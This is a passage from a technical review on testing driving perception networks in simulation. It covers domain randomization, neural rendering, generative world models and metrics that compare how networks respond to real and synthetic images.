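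Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, extended the method to cars. They scattered 36 car models in front of random photographs, covered them with textures taken from other photographs and added floating cones and spheres. They trained detectors on either these images or Virtual KITTI, then tested them on KITTI, the real recordings that Virtual KITTI imitates. Two of three detectors did better after training on the randomized images (71.5 against 64.6 average precision, and 46.3 against 36.1), while the strongest did slightly worse (78.1 against 79.7). However, the randomized set had 100,000 images and Virtual KITTI had 2,500. The researchers also stopped training when performance on the real test images levelled off, so their choice of networks depended partly on those images.

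Random placement has a cost. A distant car may cover only a few pixels, and a detector needs the road around it to recognise it. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, therefore drew the settings in order: first a type of road, then its shape and lighting, then lanes and pavements, and finally cars in the lanes and pedestrians on the pavements. They trained the same detector on each dataset and tested it on 7,500 real KITTI images:

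| Training data | Images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Virtual KITTI | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Sim 200k, from a video game | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Structured randomization | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

The hard category includes small and heavily hidden cars. In this category, on a subset of the images, training with structured randomization scored 52.5, compared with 45.6 for training on 70,000 real images from another dataset. Training on real KITTI images scored 88.8.

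Tremblay and colleagues also reported that a model trained on randomized images and then on 6,000 real ones scored 2.1 points higher than one trained on the real images alone. However, *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) found that newer two-stage methods like this train for twice as long as the real-only baseline, and that their advantage becomes negligible when the baseline trains equally long.

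### When it works and when something else works better

Recent robot experiments confirm that randomization can produce real robustness. Jin and colleagues trained networks only in simulation and tested them in more than 10,000 trials on a physical robot. Averaged over five tasks, the success rate rose from 7% without randomization to 38% with all five factors randomized. Varying only the table height raised it to 27%, and varying only the camera position raised it to 21%. The appearance factors, which are the relevant ones for a tester interested in coats and sunlight, helped least, with 15% for the background alone and 13% for the lighting alone.

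Wider randomization ranges help up to a point. In *AffordSim* (2026), a real robot had to pick up a banana whose position varied within a 10 cm window. The best network succeeded in 10% of trials when its training positions were fixed, 30% when they varied within a 10 cm window, 50% with 20 cm and 40% with 30 cm. Each setting had only ten trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% is a single trial. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a study of walking robots, found a similar pattern when it varied the physics instead of the images. Errors in forward speed were 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with medium ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones.

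Several newer methods outperform plain randomization or plain rendering:

- *DemoFoundry* (2026) uses a generative video model to vary the appearance of simulated robot demonstrations. Under altered lighting, a real robot trained this way succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, against 2 of 30 with randomization in the simulator.
- *NeuralSRender* (2026) turns CARLA images into more realistic ones. Training on these raised detection on real driving images from 35.1 to 40.6 average precision, although the comparison was with ordinary CARLA images and not with randomized ones.
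- Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, trained lidar detectors on virtual copies of two real road junctions. The virtual cars were too small and had about half as many points as real ones. Correcting both raised average precision for cars on real validation scans from about 0.56 to 0.63.

The copies that Chen and Kuo started from also contained no walking pedestrians, so they had to generate some. Varying the objects already in the scene would not have produced any.

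Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, cite several studies that found variety matters more than realism. This conflicts less than it appears to with the results for the generative methods, since those methods can supply variety too. It seems best to measure whatever is measurable and randomize the rest. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) did roughly this for industrial parts. Using the real camera's exact optics improved detection on real images, and so did replacing hand-picked textures with random materials.

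### What a pass over random settings shows

Randomization is also a way to test a network. *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, varies the background, lighting and table texture so that a network cannot succeed by fitting one fixed scene. Unlike changing one factor at a time, randomizing several at once can also reveal interactions that nobody thought to test.

Training images can look absurd because the trained model is then evaluated on real images, but in a simulated test, the simulated images are the evidence. Missing a car covered in a photograph of a dog hardly matters on the road, and finding it is weak evidence that the detector would find a muddy white van.

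A clean result is also a statement about the chosen distribution. Let q be that distribution and p the probability that a draw from it violates the tolerance. If N independent draws produce no violation, then with 95% confidence

p < 3/N, approximately.

A thousand draws from q without a violation show that violations occur in less than about 0.3% of draws from q in this simulator, but violations could still be common in particular parts of the range.

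For example, suppose a network loses a pedestrian, who is still visible in the image, whenever three things coincide:

- The sun is less than 6 degrees above the horizon. The tester draws its height uniformly from 0 to 60 degrees, so this happens in 10% of draws.
- The sun is within 9 degrees of straight ahead. The tester draws its direction uniformly from the full circle, so this happens in 5% of draws.
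- The road is very wet, above 0.8 on the simulator's scale from 0 to 1. This happens in 20% of draws.

All three occur together in 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001 of draws. The network fails every time in low sun on a wet road, yet 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing that combination. Even if it is drawn once, the pass rate will be 99.9%.

Someone who drives home west on winter evenings might spend 2% of their driving in these conditions. For that person, the network fails 20 times as often as it does under q.

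More draws help, but if the failure also required a fourth condition that holds a tenth of the time, it would be ten times rarer still. Narrowing the range takes far fewer draws. If the tester draws only low sun straight ahead and lets the wetness vary, a fifth of the draws fail, and 20 draws would miss the problem only about 1% of the time. But the tester has to suspect low sun first, and neither method will reveal the failure if the simulator doesn't render the glare.

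### When the same simulator trains and tests

Training on random draws makes the average loss small under q and R_sim. Testing on fresh draws from the same generator estimates performance under the same q and R_sim, so a pass mainly shows that the training succeeded.

In an early study of domain randomization, Tobin and colleagues found that their networks' error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images and about 1.5 cm on real ones. They had held back some simulated images to check for overfitting to particular images, but such a check cannot detect overfitting to the simulator.

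In *VLK* (2026), randomizing light and camera position in training raised a humanoid robot's walking success from 41% to 90%. The tests were simulated and varied the same two factors, so the result is weak evidence about how much the randomization helps a real robot.

A network can overfit to the textures and noise in simulated data. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a finding that fine detail varies less in synthetic images than in real ones, probably because the textures are more limited. A network trained on such images may learn to ignore the simulator's texture changes without learning to ignore real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a network trained with simple Gaussian noise may overfit to it and fail when real noise depends on the scene.

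Including real data in the training doesn't necessarily solve this. *Physical AI* describes robot experiments in which the best networks, trained on both simulated and real data, could tell the two apart. Such a network could be invariant to a coat in simulation but not on the road.

### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to **hold back some factors or values**, so that the test contains variations that the network never met in training. Jin and colleagues' simulated tests did this, with new textures and clutter and with shifts in lighting, camera and table height. For a network trained without randomization, all of these factors were new. The table compares success in those tests with success on the real robot:

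| Task | No randomization: simulated | No randomization: real | All factors: simulated | All factors: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 14% | 2.7% | 54% | 49.7% |
| Place a cup | 11% | 5.4% | 44% | 41.0% |
| Stack bowls | 36% | 26.2% | 65% | 63.1% |
| Place two bottles | 19% | 1.5% | 52% | 23.8% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 17% | 0.0% | 49% | 11.5% |

Tests with held-back factors correctly showed that randomization helps on every task, but they were much worse at predicting how well the robot would do. Jin and colleagues tried ten training set-ups on five tasks, and the simulated score was higher than the real one in all 50 comparisons. For the hammer, it was more than four times the real score. The real tests did not exactly reproduce the simulated conditions, and some of the gap may come from the physics of grasping and hitting rather than from perception. Still, holding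 back factors is useful for choosing between training methods but unreliable for deciding whether a network is good enough.

Another remedy is to **test in a second simulator**, but this works only if it differs from the first in the respect that matters. *LARD 2.0* (2026) trained runway detectors for aircraft on images from several simulators and virtual globes, then tested them on images from the other sources. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps performed reasonably well on each other's images because the two sources look alike, so passing on one after training on the other proves little. Flight Simulator is a harder test because its textures and lighting are different.

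A failure in the second simulator is more informative than a pass, because it shows that the pass in the first depended on that simulator. It doesn't show which of the two is closer to reality, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that simulators can give different results for the same driving system. In *LARD 2.0*, the detector trained on all the sources did best on average, but a tester who trains on both simulators no longer has an independent one to test on.

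The most direct remedy is to reserve some real recordings for testing. Tobin and colleagues collected 480 webcam images, enough to show that the error on real images was at least three times the error in simulation, which more simulated images would not have revealed. But the researchers didn't control the room's lighting or move the camera, so their images measure average accuracy, not invariance to lighting or camera position.

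## Scenes reconstructed or edited by neural networks

Neural networks can also turn real recordings into new tests by changing the weather, lowering the sun or adding a pedestrian, ideally without altering anything else in the scene.

Starting from a recording narrows the reality gap because the recording captures many of the details that simulators get wrong, such as real coats, worn lane markings and the camera's own image processing. The gap in the recorded condition, g(n), is therefore small. But an invariance test also depends on g(n′), the gap after the change, and the networks that make the change introduce errors.

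### Image-to-image translation

An image translator changes the style of a picture but keeps its content. Testers use translators to make simulated images look photographic, or to make a clear road look rainy.

Many image translators are generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. One such network, pix2pix, learns from matched pairs of images and also penalises every pixel that differs from the true picture. CycleGAN needs no pairs, because it trains one generator, G₁, to make simulated images look real and another, G₂, to turn them back, and penalises the difference between the original image x and G₂(G₁(x)).

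This round trip should preserve the content, but the penalty applies only to the end result. If all the simulator's lane markings are yellow, G₁ can turn them white and G₂ can turn them yellow again without penalty. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) lists other known faults of such networks, including colours that bleed into neighbouring objects, missing objects and invented ones.

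Lambertenghi and Stocco trained pix2pix to produce photographs from label maps, which record only the class of each pixel, such as "road" or "vehicle". This makes a clothing test meaningless, because changing a virtual coat from grey to checked leaves the label map unchanged. The perception network passes the test without ever receiving an image of the new coat.

### Whether image quality predicts driving behaviour

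In 2024, Lambertenghi and Stocco tested a vehicle detector on about 1,000 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI, and a lane-keeping network on 197 pairs from a small robot car's track and its simulator. They translated the simulated images with CycleGAN and pix2pix, each at three stages of training. All six translators narrowed the gap in steering error, but only the longest-trained CycleGAN did so for vehicle detection.

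They then checked whether 13 standard measures of image quality tracked the networks' errors. One of these, PSNR, measures how closely two images match pixel by pixel. They also built their own measure, which compares only the regions that matter most to the task (vehicles or road). The table gives each measure's correlation with prediction error, as a range across the three stages of training.

| | PSNR (should be negative) | Task-specific mismatch (should be positive) |
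|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detection, CycleGAN | −0.09 to 0.08 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| Vehicle detection, pix2pix | 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.49 to 0.57 |
| Lane keeping, CycleGAN | −0.45 to −0.33 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Lane keeping, pix2pix | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

With pix2pix, the vehicle detector made larger errors on the images that were closer to the real ones by PSNR. The task-specific measure always correlated with error in the expected direction, but even a correlation of 0.57 explains only about a third of the variation in error. For the one translator that closed the gap in vehicle detection, the correlation was 0.15, which explains about 2%.

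In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, Amini and Nejati (2024) tested whether translating images makes test results more accurate without hiding faults. They compared CycleGAN, neural style transfer (which applies the texture of one image to the content of another) and their own translator, SAEVAE. For four lane-keeping networks, the typical steering error was 0.245 on images like those used in training, 0.522 on images from a different simulator and 0.364 on the same images after SAEVAE translated them. However, the training images did not come from real roads either, so this result provides little evidence about transfer to reality.

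Their vehicle detection test did use real images, again from KITTI. SAEVAE raised average precision on the simulated images from 0.0065 to 0.0079, while CycleGAN lowered it to 0.0038. But the detector scored only 0.0143 on real images. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the detector barely worked, and the differences mean little. Still, CycleGAN did best in one study and worst in the other on the same two datasets, so each trained translator should be checked separately.

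SAEVAE also made the simulated cars leave their lane less often, with one network's average falling from 2.47 to 1.47 departures per road. Amini and Nejati count this as an improvement, since unfamiliar-looking images can cause false alarms. But without real drives on the same roads, nobody can tell whether SAEVAE removed false alarms or hid real failures. The two also report that translation did not reduce the number of faults revealed, but they estimated that number by grouping the networks' internal responses, without observing any faults on a road.

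### Radiance fields and Gaussian splatting

Neural rendering rebuilds the scene in 3D, whereas image translators work on 2D images. Its input is a recorded drive, with camera images, the position of each camera, and usually lidar scans and boxes around moving vehicles. Training adjusts the reconstruction until its renderings match the recorded images. The reconstruction can then produce images from new viewpoints.

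A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that gives the colour and density of any point in the scene. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large set of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. To compute a pixel, it follows a ray from the camera and blends the blobs along it:

c = Σ cᵢ αᵢ Tᵢ, with Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁).

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th blob, αᵢ is its opacity along the ray and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front of it. A NeRF blends sample points along the ray in much the same way.

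*Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Patakin, Shirokov and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for lidar too, with distances in place of colours. This can give the wrong distance when blobs are semi-transparent. If a ray meets a half-transparent blob at 10 m and a solid wall at 30 m, the formula gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 m, a point in empty air. Reproducing reflections in camera images often takes several semi-transparent blobs, while lidar needs one opaque blob on the surface. Patakin and colleagues therefore give each blob one opacity for the camera and another for the lidar.

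Each moving vehicle has its own set of blobs, so a tester can shift or delete the vehicle. The reconstruction also provides the distance to each surface, which the standard fog formula requires.

Lighting is harder to change, because each blob's colour combines the surface's colour with the light that fell on it during the recording. A surface that reflects 20% of the light in full sun looks the same as one that reflects 40% in light half as strong. Unless another model separates surface colour from lighting, lowering the virtual sun leaves the old shadows in place. Deleting a parked car leaves its shadow on the road, and a pedestrian copied from a sunny street into a shaded one stays sunlit.

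Renderings also get worse away from the recorded path, where they include surfaces that the cameras captured poorly or not at all. They may have too little sensor noise, because the noise differs in every frame and fitting many frames at once tends to average it away.

### How detectors respond to rendered images

Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure on a large scale whether perception networks respond the same way to rendered and real driving images, in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* They reconstructed drives from nuScenes, a public dataset, with the NeRF method NeuRAD. They held back some frames from the reconstruction, rendered the same views and ran three detectors on both the real and the rendered images.

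They also fine-tuned the detectors to tolerate rendering artefacts. One method added rendered images to the training data. Another used a translator to give real photographs similar artefacts, which takes far fewer resources than reconstructing more drives. The first two columns of figures in the table show average precision. Agreement compares each detector's outputs on the two versions, and 100 means the outputs match.

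| Detector and fine-tuning data | Real | Rendered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D, real images only | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| FCOS3D, with rendered images | 31.2 | 23.5 | 58.7 |
| FCOS3D, with imitated artefacts | 32.5 | 24.5 | 57.3 |
| PETR, real images only | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| PETR, with rendered images | 35.1 | 29.3 | 70.7 |
| PETR, with imitated artefacts | 31.4 | 26.1 | 67.9 |
| BEVFormer, real images only | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |
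| BEVFormer, with rendered images | 38.5 | 31.7 | 78.9 |
| BEVFormer, with imitated artefacts | 37.5 | 33.0 | 80.7 |

Before the extra fine-tuning, PETR and BEVFormer performed almost equally well on real images but differed by nine points on rendered ones. A simulator can therefore be much less suitable for one network than for another.

These were also the easy views, because each lay between frames that NeuRAD had trained on. When Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual car sideways, BEVFormer's agreement with its detections on the real images fell from 77.4 to 68.3 at 1 m and 59.5 at 2 m, even though they had fine-tuned it on imitated artefacts. Part of this drop may be legitimate, since a different view can hide different objects. A network that maps road edges scored only 5.2 on views rotated by 90 degrees. Adding rotated renderings to its training data raised the score to 17.3,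 so part of the problem was unfamiliar viewpoints rather than poor rendering.

The researchers left out night scenes and heavy rain, which an invariance test would need to cover, because no neural renderer for driving could handle lens flare or spray at the time.

Renderers have improved since 2024. On held-out frames from the Waymo Open Dataset, Patakin and colleagues' method had a typical pixel error of about 8 brightness steps out of 255, compared with 11 for the best earlier method they tried. The gaps that Lindström and colleagues measured are probably smaller now, but developers would have to remeasure them for each network.

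### Does tolerance of artefacts validate the simulator?

Fine-tuning changes the network but not the simulator. If the developer puts the fine-tuned network in the car, the higher agreement is a real gain, because that network treats real and simulated images more alike. If the developer fine-tunes a copy for simulation and ships the original, the simulated tests are run on a different network from the one in the car.

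A smaller gap can also be misleading. With imitated artefacts, the gap between PETR's scores on real and rendered images shrank from 18.4 points to 5.3, but more than half of that reduction (7.2 points) came from PETR getting worse on real images.

Even when real performance holds up, the agreement applies only to scenes rendered as the cameras recorded them. Fine-tuning cannot prepare a network for effects that the renderer leaves out, such as glare from a reflective jacket. It may also teach the network to ignore smears that matter on the road, such as those caused by water on the lens. Fine-tuning can make a simulator more usable for a particular network, but validating an invariance test still requires real images taken under the altered condition.

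### Diffusion and world models

A diffusion model generates an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Inputs such as a text prompt, a depth map or a recorded image steer the result. A driving world model also takes in recent frames and the car's latest action, then generates the next frames, so the scene responds to the driving.

*GAIA-2* (2025) describes a world model from the British company Wayve. Its inputs include the car's speed, the time of day, the weather, the lane layout and the positions of other road users. OmniDreams, which NVIDIA presented in June 2026, takes as input a text prompt, a simulator's description of the next moment and its own recent frames. It can generate night and snow versions of the same scene.

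The model has to generate any details that its inputs don't specify. *NeuralSRender* includes a version of its video model that received only depth information from CARLA. A detector trained on this version's output had an average precision of 30.9 on real images, compared with 35.1 for one trained on the unprocessed CARLA images. The precision may have been lower because depth maps don't show colours or flat details such as number plates. However, training on the same output improved pixel labelling from 32.4 to 37.4, so the output needed testing on more than one task.

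As in conventional simulators, unintended changes to a scene can make a test wrongly fail a network or pass it too easily. If a generative model used to add rain also erases a distant cyclist, the network being tested correctly reports no cyclist, but the test records a failure. If the generative model lightens a pedestrian's dark coat, the pedestrian may be easier to detect, and the network may pass when it otherwise would not. If it shifts a lane marking by 20 cm, a steering network should change its answer, but the test would count that change as a failure.

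When an edit changes only a person's coat, the tester can copy everything outside the coat's outline back from the original image. This doesn't work for rain, which affects the whole picture. As a control, the tester can run the editing model once with the same random seed and an instruction to change nothing, then compare the network's detections on the output with those on the original recording. If they differ, the editing process affects the network's detections even without added rain.

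Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, note that testers can partly check a reconstruction against its source recording, but a generated future has no such recording. They compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona. Vista scored better for video realism (151 against 159, where lower is better) but carried out the requested manoeuvre only 33% of the time, against 54% for Epona. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the instructions concerned driving, not weather. Still, a realism score clearly cannot replace checking that the model did what the tester asked. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLens*, similarly found that driving world models with strong textures often violate physics.

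### Company reports and measured agreement

By the end of 2026, several developers had neural simulators that could change weather or lighting on request, but few had published evidence that their output agreed with real data. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, describes a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The model generates camera and lidar data and changes the weather or time of day from a text prompt. Waymo says it stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splatting fails, but the announcement shows examples without giving figures for agreement with real drives.

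Wayve says that tests in GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, closely mirror real driving results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. EVMagz attributes the finding about real driving results to early internal tests. The lower rejection rate means that more of the generated tests were usable, but it does not show that their results transfer.

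Waabi has published a number. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a score of 99.7% from paired real and simulated drives, calculated as

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

The distance is the gap between the truck's paths in the two versions. If it is relative to the distance travelled, 0.3% of a 300 m drive is 0.9 m, or about a quarter of a lane. Paired drives are the right kind of evidence, but matching paths do not show that the perception network's outputs matched. The truck may follow the same path whether or not it detects a pedestrian on the pavement.

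NVIDIA ranked four driving systems by incident rate in OmniDreams and got the same order as in NuRec, its simulator based on reconstructed drives. Two unrelated rankings of four systems would match one time in 24. But NuRec is also a simulator, so the result doesn't show whether either ranking matches how the systems perform on real roads.

*DecoupleGS* (2026) ran one driving network on recorded frames and on renderings of them. The network's planned path was off by an average of 0.76 m on real images, 0.82 m on renderings from DecoupleGS's own Gaussian splatting, and 0.94 to 1.15 m on renderings from three other neural simulators. These averages could hide larger differences in individual scenes. Like Waabi's paired drives, the comparison reproduced recorded conditions, so it measures g(n) but not g(n′).

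## Measuring the gap as the perception network sees it

Waabi and DecoupleGS compared the paths that a vehicle took or planned, which is only one way to compare a real scene with its simulated version. A tester can compare the two at four levels, each with its own blind spot:

| Level | What the tester compares | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Pixels or lidar points | A small difference that changes the output |
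| Internal features | Values inside the network | Whether the features that differ affect the output |
| Outputs | Boxes, labels or steering angles | The same output based on different evidence |
| Decisive evidence | The parts of the image that determine the output | Errors in the method that finds those parts |

### Raw signals and internal features

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Small objects barely affect the score, so a simulated image can score well even if a pedestrian in it is badly rendered. In an image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 25 m away covers about 0.2% of the picture.

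The Chamfer distance has the same weakness for lidar. It is the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, calculated in both directions. Suppose a simulator leaves out all 50 points on a pedestrian in a scan of 100,000 points, and the nearest simulated points are 1 m away. The average distance from real to simulated points rises by only half a millimetre. Degenstein and colleagues also cite a comparison that found the Chamfer distance only moderately sensitive to point density. Counting the points on one object avoids the problem. Huch and colleagues did this and found that simulated cars lost fewer points with distance than real ones.

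Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, work out when similar pixels guarantee similar network outputs. If the network's output stays within tolerance for every image within a distance r of the simulated one, and the real image also lies within r, the outputs for the real and simulated images must agree to within that tolerance. But r can be tiny, because some changes too small for a person to see can alter a network's output.

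Experiments disagree about how useful image scores are. With pix2pix, Lambertenghi and Stocco found that higher SSIM scores, like higher PSNR scores, went with larger vehicle detection errors (correlations of 0.18 to 0.26). For neural renderings, Lindström and colleagues found that better image scores went with closer agreement between detections. The link was strongest for LPIPS and FID, which compare features from a general-purpose network instead of pixels. One likely reason is that Lindström and colleagues included renderings of widely varying quality, such as views shifted sideways, while Lambertenghi and Stocco looked at differences between individual images from the same translator. Image scores may therefore be more useful for rejecting a poor renderer than for deciding whether to trust a particular image.

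Comparing a network's internal features gives a measurement closer to how the network processes the data. *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (2025) runs simulated and real images through networks that robots use for vision, then measures the distance between the average simulated and average real features. These averages can match even when the features differ, as when a feature is −1 and +1 in two simulated images and 0 in both real ones. For lidar, *A Realism Metric for Generated LiDAR Point Clouds* (Triess, Rist and colleagues, 2022) gets its features by training a network to classify real and synthetic point clouds. The resulting score gives some indication of how well a segmentation network will perform on the data. Neither approach separates the features that affect the output from those that don't.

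### A detector as the judge of a camera model

Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, judge a simulated camera by whether a detector performs equally well on its images and on real ones. Their detector finds small red and green cones for a one-sixth-scale car. The method has four steps:

1. Take one cone and the 120 × 120 pixel patch around it.
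2. Collect every real and simulated patch with a similar layout, meaning that the labelled cones overlap by at least 0.8 when one patch is laid over the other.
3. Score the detector on each patch by the overlap between its box and the true one. Compare the real and simulated scores using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which scores must shift to turn one distribution into the other.
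4. Repeat for every cone and average the distances.

The method doesn't need exact pairs, which are hard to obtain. Elmquist and colleagues rendered the same scenes twice, with the virtual camera typically shifted by about 1 cm and rotated by about 1 degree between renders. Comparing the scores pair by pair gave a larger difference than comparing their distributions, even though both sets of images came from the same simulator.

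They also report how many real patches have a simulated counterpart. Fewer than 20% of the green cones had one when they compared the lab with a simulated hallway, so a small distance in that comparison would apply to only a minority of cases.

A detector trained on real images performed almost equally well on real and simulated images of the lab. The gap was about as small as the one between two sets of real images. It was much larger for a detector trained on simulated images.

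The second detector also performed similarly in the simulated lab and the simulated hallway, but its performance differed more between the real lab and the real hallway. If location is treated as an irrelevant factor, this is a case of false confidence. The simulated camera had no noise or blur, which may have contributed.

Comparing the distributions of real and simulated scores can hide errors on individual objects. Suppose a detector scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two real cones, and 0.5 and 0.9 on their simulated copies. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores is zero, although each simulated score is off by 0.4. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, avoid this by matching each real object with its simulated copy and averaging the absolute differences in score. They compared two models of how lunar terrain reflects light, using a rock detector trained on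 real photographs. The average difference was 0.23 for a general-purpose model and 0.32 for the Hapke model, which planetary scientists use for the Moon. Even the smaller difference is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a second set of real photographs for comparison, it is unclear how much of it comes from small differences in camera position.

### Counting only the mistakes that matter

Cheng and colleagues define safety-aware fidelity, which requires a detector's outputs on real and simulated images to agree only about objects that affect safety. At low speed, for example, it is harmless if the detector finds a car 200 m away in the real image and misses it in the simulated one. But if the detector misses a nearby pedestrian in the real image, it should also miss the pedestrian in the simulated one.

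The experiment used three detectors and 90 KITTI photographs, which were restyled in three ways to look synthetic. An inconsistency was an object that a detector missed in only one version of an image. Objects missed only in the real image correspond to false confidence, and objects missed only in the synthetic one correspond to false alarms. The experiment then tested 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness to reduce the total number of inconsistencies.

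For the Faster R-CNN detector and CARLA-style images, the number of safety-relevant disagreements ranged from 215 with the best settings to 244 with the worst. When the researchers counted all objects, the lowest total was 462, so more than half of the disagreements probably involved objects that did not matter for safety. But 215 is still more than two per image. The best settings also differed between detectors, and the researchers chose and scored them on the same 90 images.

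They counted any object above a certain size in the image as "safety-relevant", which they acknowledge is an oversimplification. A small pedestrian stepping into the road may matter more than a large parked van. Adding the two kinds of inconsistency together also treats a missed hazard and a false alarm as equally serious, whereas a safety case would need them reported separately.

### Mapping the decisive evidence

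Even when a network's outputs for the real and synthetic images agree on every nearby object, the reasons for those outputs may differ. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that steers 20 degrees left in both versions of a scene. It may be reacting to a pedestrian in the real image and to a traffic sign in the synthetic one. Comparing the steering angles would not reveal this difference.

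Earlier work used attention maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. *A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (Park, Pahk and colleagues, 2023) measured the realism of CARLA images by the similarity of a lane-detection network's attention maps. Lambertenghi and Stocco checked whether the highlighted pixels lay on vehicles or lanes. The image measure that best tracked the vehicle detector's output errors correlated in the wrong direction with the detector's attention errors, which suggests that the two kinds of error are not closely linked.

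In November 2026, Safaei and colleagues published a fuller version of their own method, decisive-feature fidelity. It keeps the perception network frozen and works as follows:

1. **Reduce the output to one number, s.** For a steering network, this is the steering value. For a segmentation network, it is the average probability that a pixel belongs to, say, a lane line.
2. **Set a target** that differs from the present value of s by 0.1.
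3. **Adjust the image** in 60 or 80 small steps to bring s towards the target while changing the image as little as possible.
4. **Choose a result.** Among the versions that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, keep the one closest to the original image. If none does, keep the version with the largest shift.
5. **Make a map** of how much each pixel changed, and average it over a 16 × 16 grid.
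6. **Repeat for the other image** of the pair, and take the mean squared difference between the two maps.

For an original image x and an altered image x′, step 3 minimises

(s(x′) − s_target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′).

The first term pushes the output towards the target, the second penalises large changes, and the third (total variation) penalises speckle. The weights w and λ set the balance between them. If the smallest change that shifts the steering alters the lane markings, those markings are the decisive evidence. The search may find a small change that isn't the smallest possible, so the map is an approximation.

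### From pixels to concepts

A difference between two maps shows that the evidence moved, but an engineer also needs to know what to fix. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, published in October, therefore group the evidence by type of object. A separate segmentation network assigns each grid cell to one of 19 classes, such as road, building or sky. The importance of class k is

c_k = total evidence in cells of class k / number of cells of class k.

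Subtracting the real value from the synthetic one shows which classes are more decisive in the synthetic image. In a comparison of 2,126 KITTI frames with their copies in Virtual KITTI 2, terrain, walls and sky were more decisive for the steering network in the synthetic images, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings were less so. An engineer might respond by checking how the simulator renders terrain and sky.

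The steering results should be treated with caution. In a sample of 50 runs, the search typically ended 0.40 from its target, five times the researchers' convergence threshold of 0.08. For the two segmentation networks, the typical distance was below 0.01. Mistakes by the segmentation network that supplies the classes can also look like shifts in evidence.

In the November study, poles and terrain lost importance on average, whereas in the October study terrain gained importance for steering, and poles for both segmentation networks. These results are compatible because the synthetic images came from different sources, but a list of shifted classes evidently applies only to one image source and one network.

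### What the benchmark found

The November benchmark uses 96 KITTI frames from three drives. Ten diffusion-based generators each produced a synthetic version of every frame, guided by the label maps of Virtual KITTI 2. Three frozen networks processed the images, one each for steering, drivable area and lane lines. This gives 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 cases.

Safaei and colleagues ranked the cases by apparent fidelity (SSIM combined with agreement between the outputs) and by mismatch in the evidence. The 426 flagged cases, 14.8% of the total, ranked high on both. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 13.5% of cases would do so by chance. High apparent fidelity therefore did not make a mismatch less likely. If it were a useful sign of matching evidence, the share would have been closer to zero.

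| | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases, out of 960 | 163 | 116 | 147 |
| Correlation of output agreement with evidence distance, main scenes | 0.22 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| The same correlation, held-out scenes | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Correlation between two ways of measuring evidence distance | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

On 60 pairs from two drives that the generators had not trained on, the correlations in the second and third rows were close to zero. They would be close to −1 if matching outputs reliably meant matching evidence. The distance between the networks' internal features also correlated only weakly with evidence distance, no more than 0.20 in either direction.

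The rule is relative, so a case with "high" apparent fidelity can still be a poor match. On a scale where 1 means identical outputs, average agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. The paper's example of a well-matched lane-line case scores only 0.20. In many of the flagged pairs, the outputs may therefore differ substantially rather than match for different reasons.

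### Could the maps be noise?

Random evidence maps would also produce correlations near zero. To rule this out, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch added in the top left corner. The brightness of the patch indicated the correct steering value for the first copy but was useless to the second, which therefore had to use the road.

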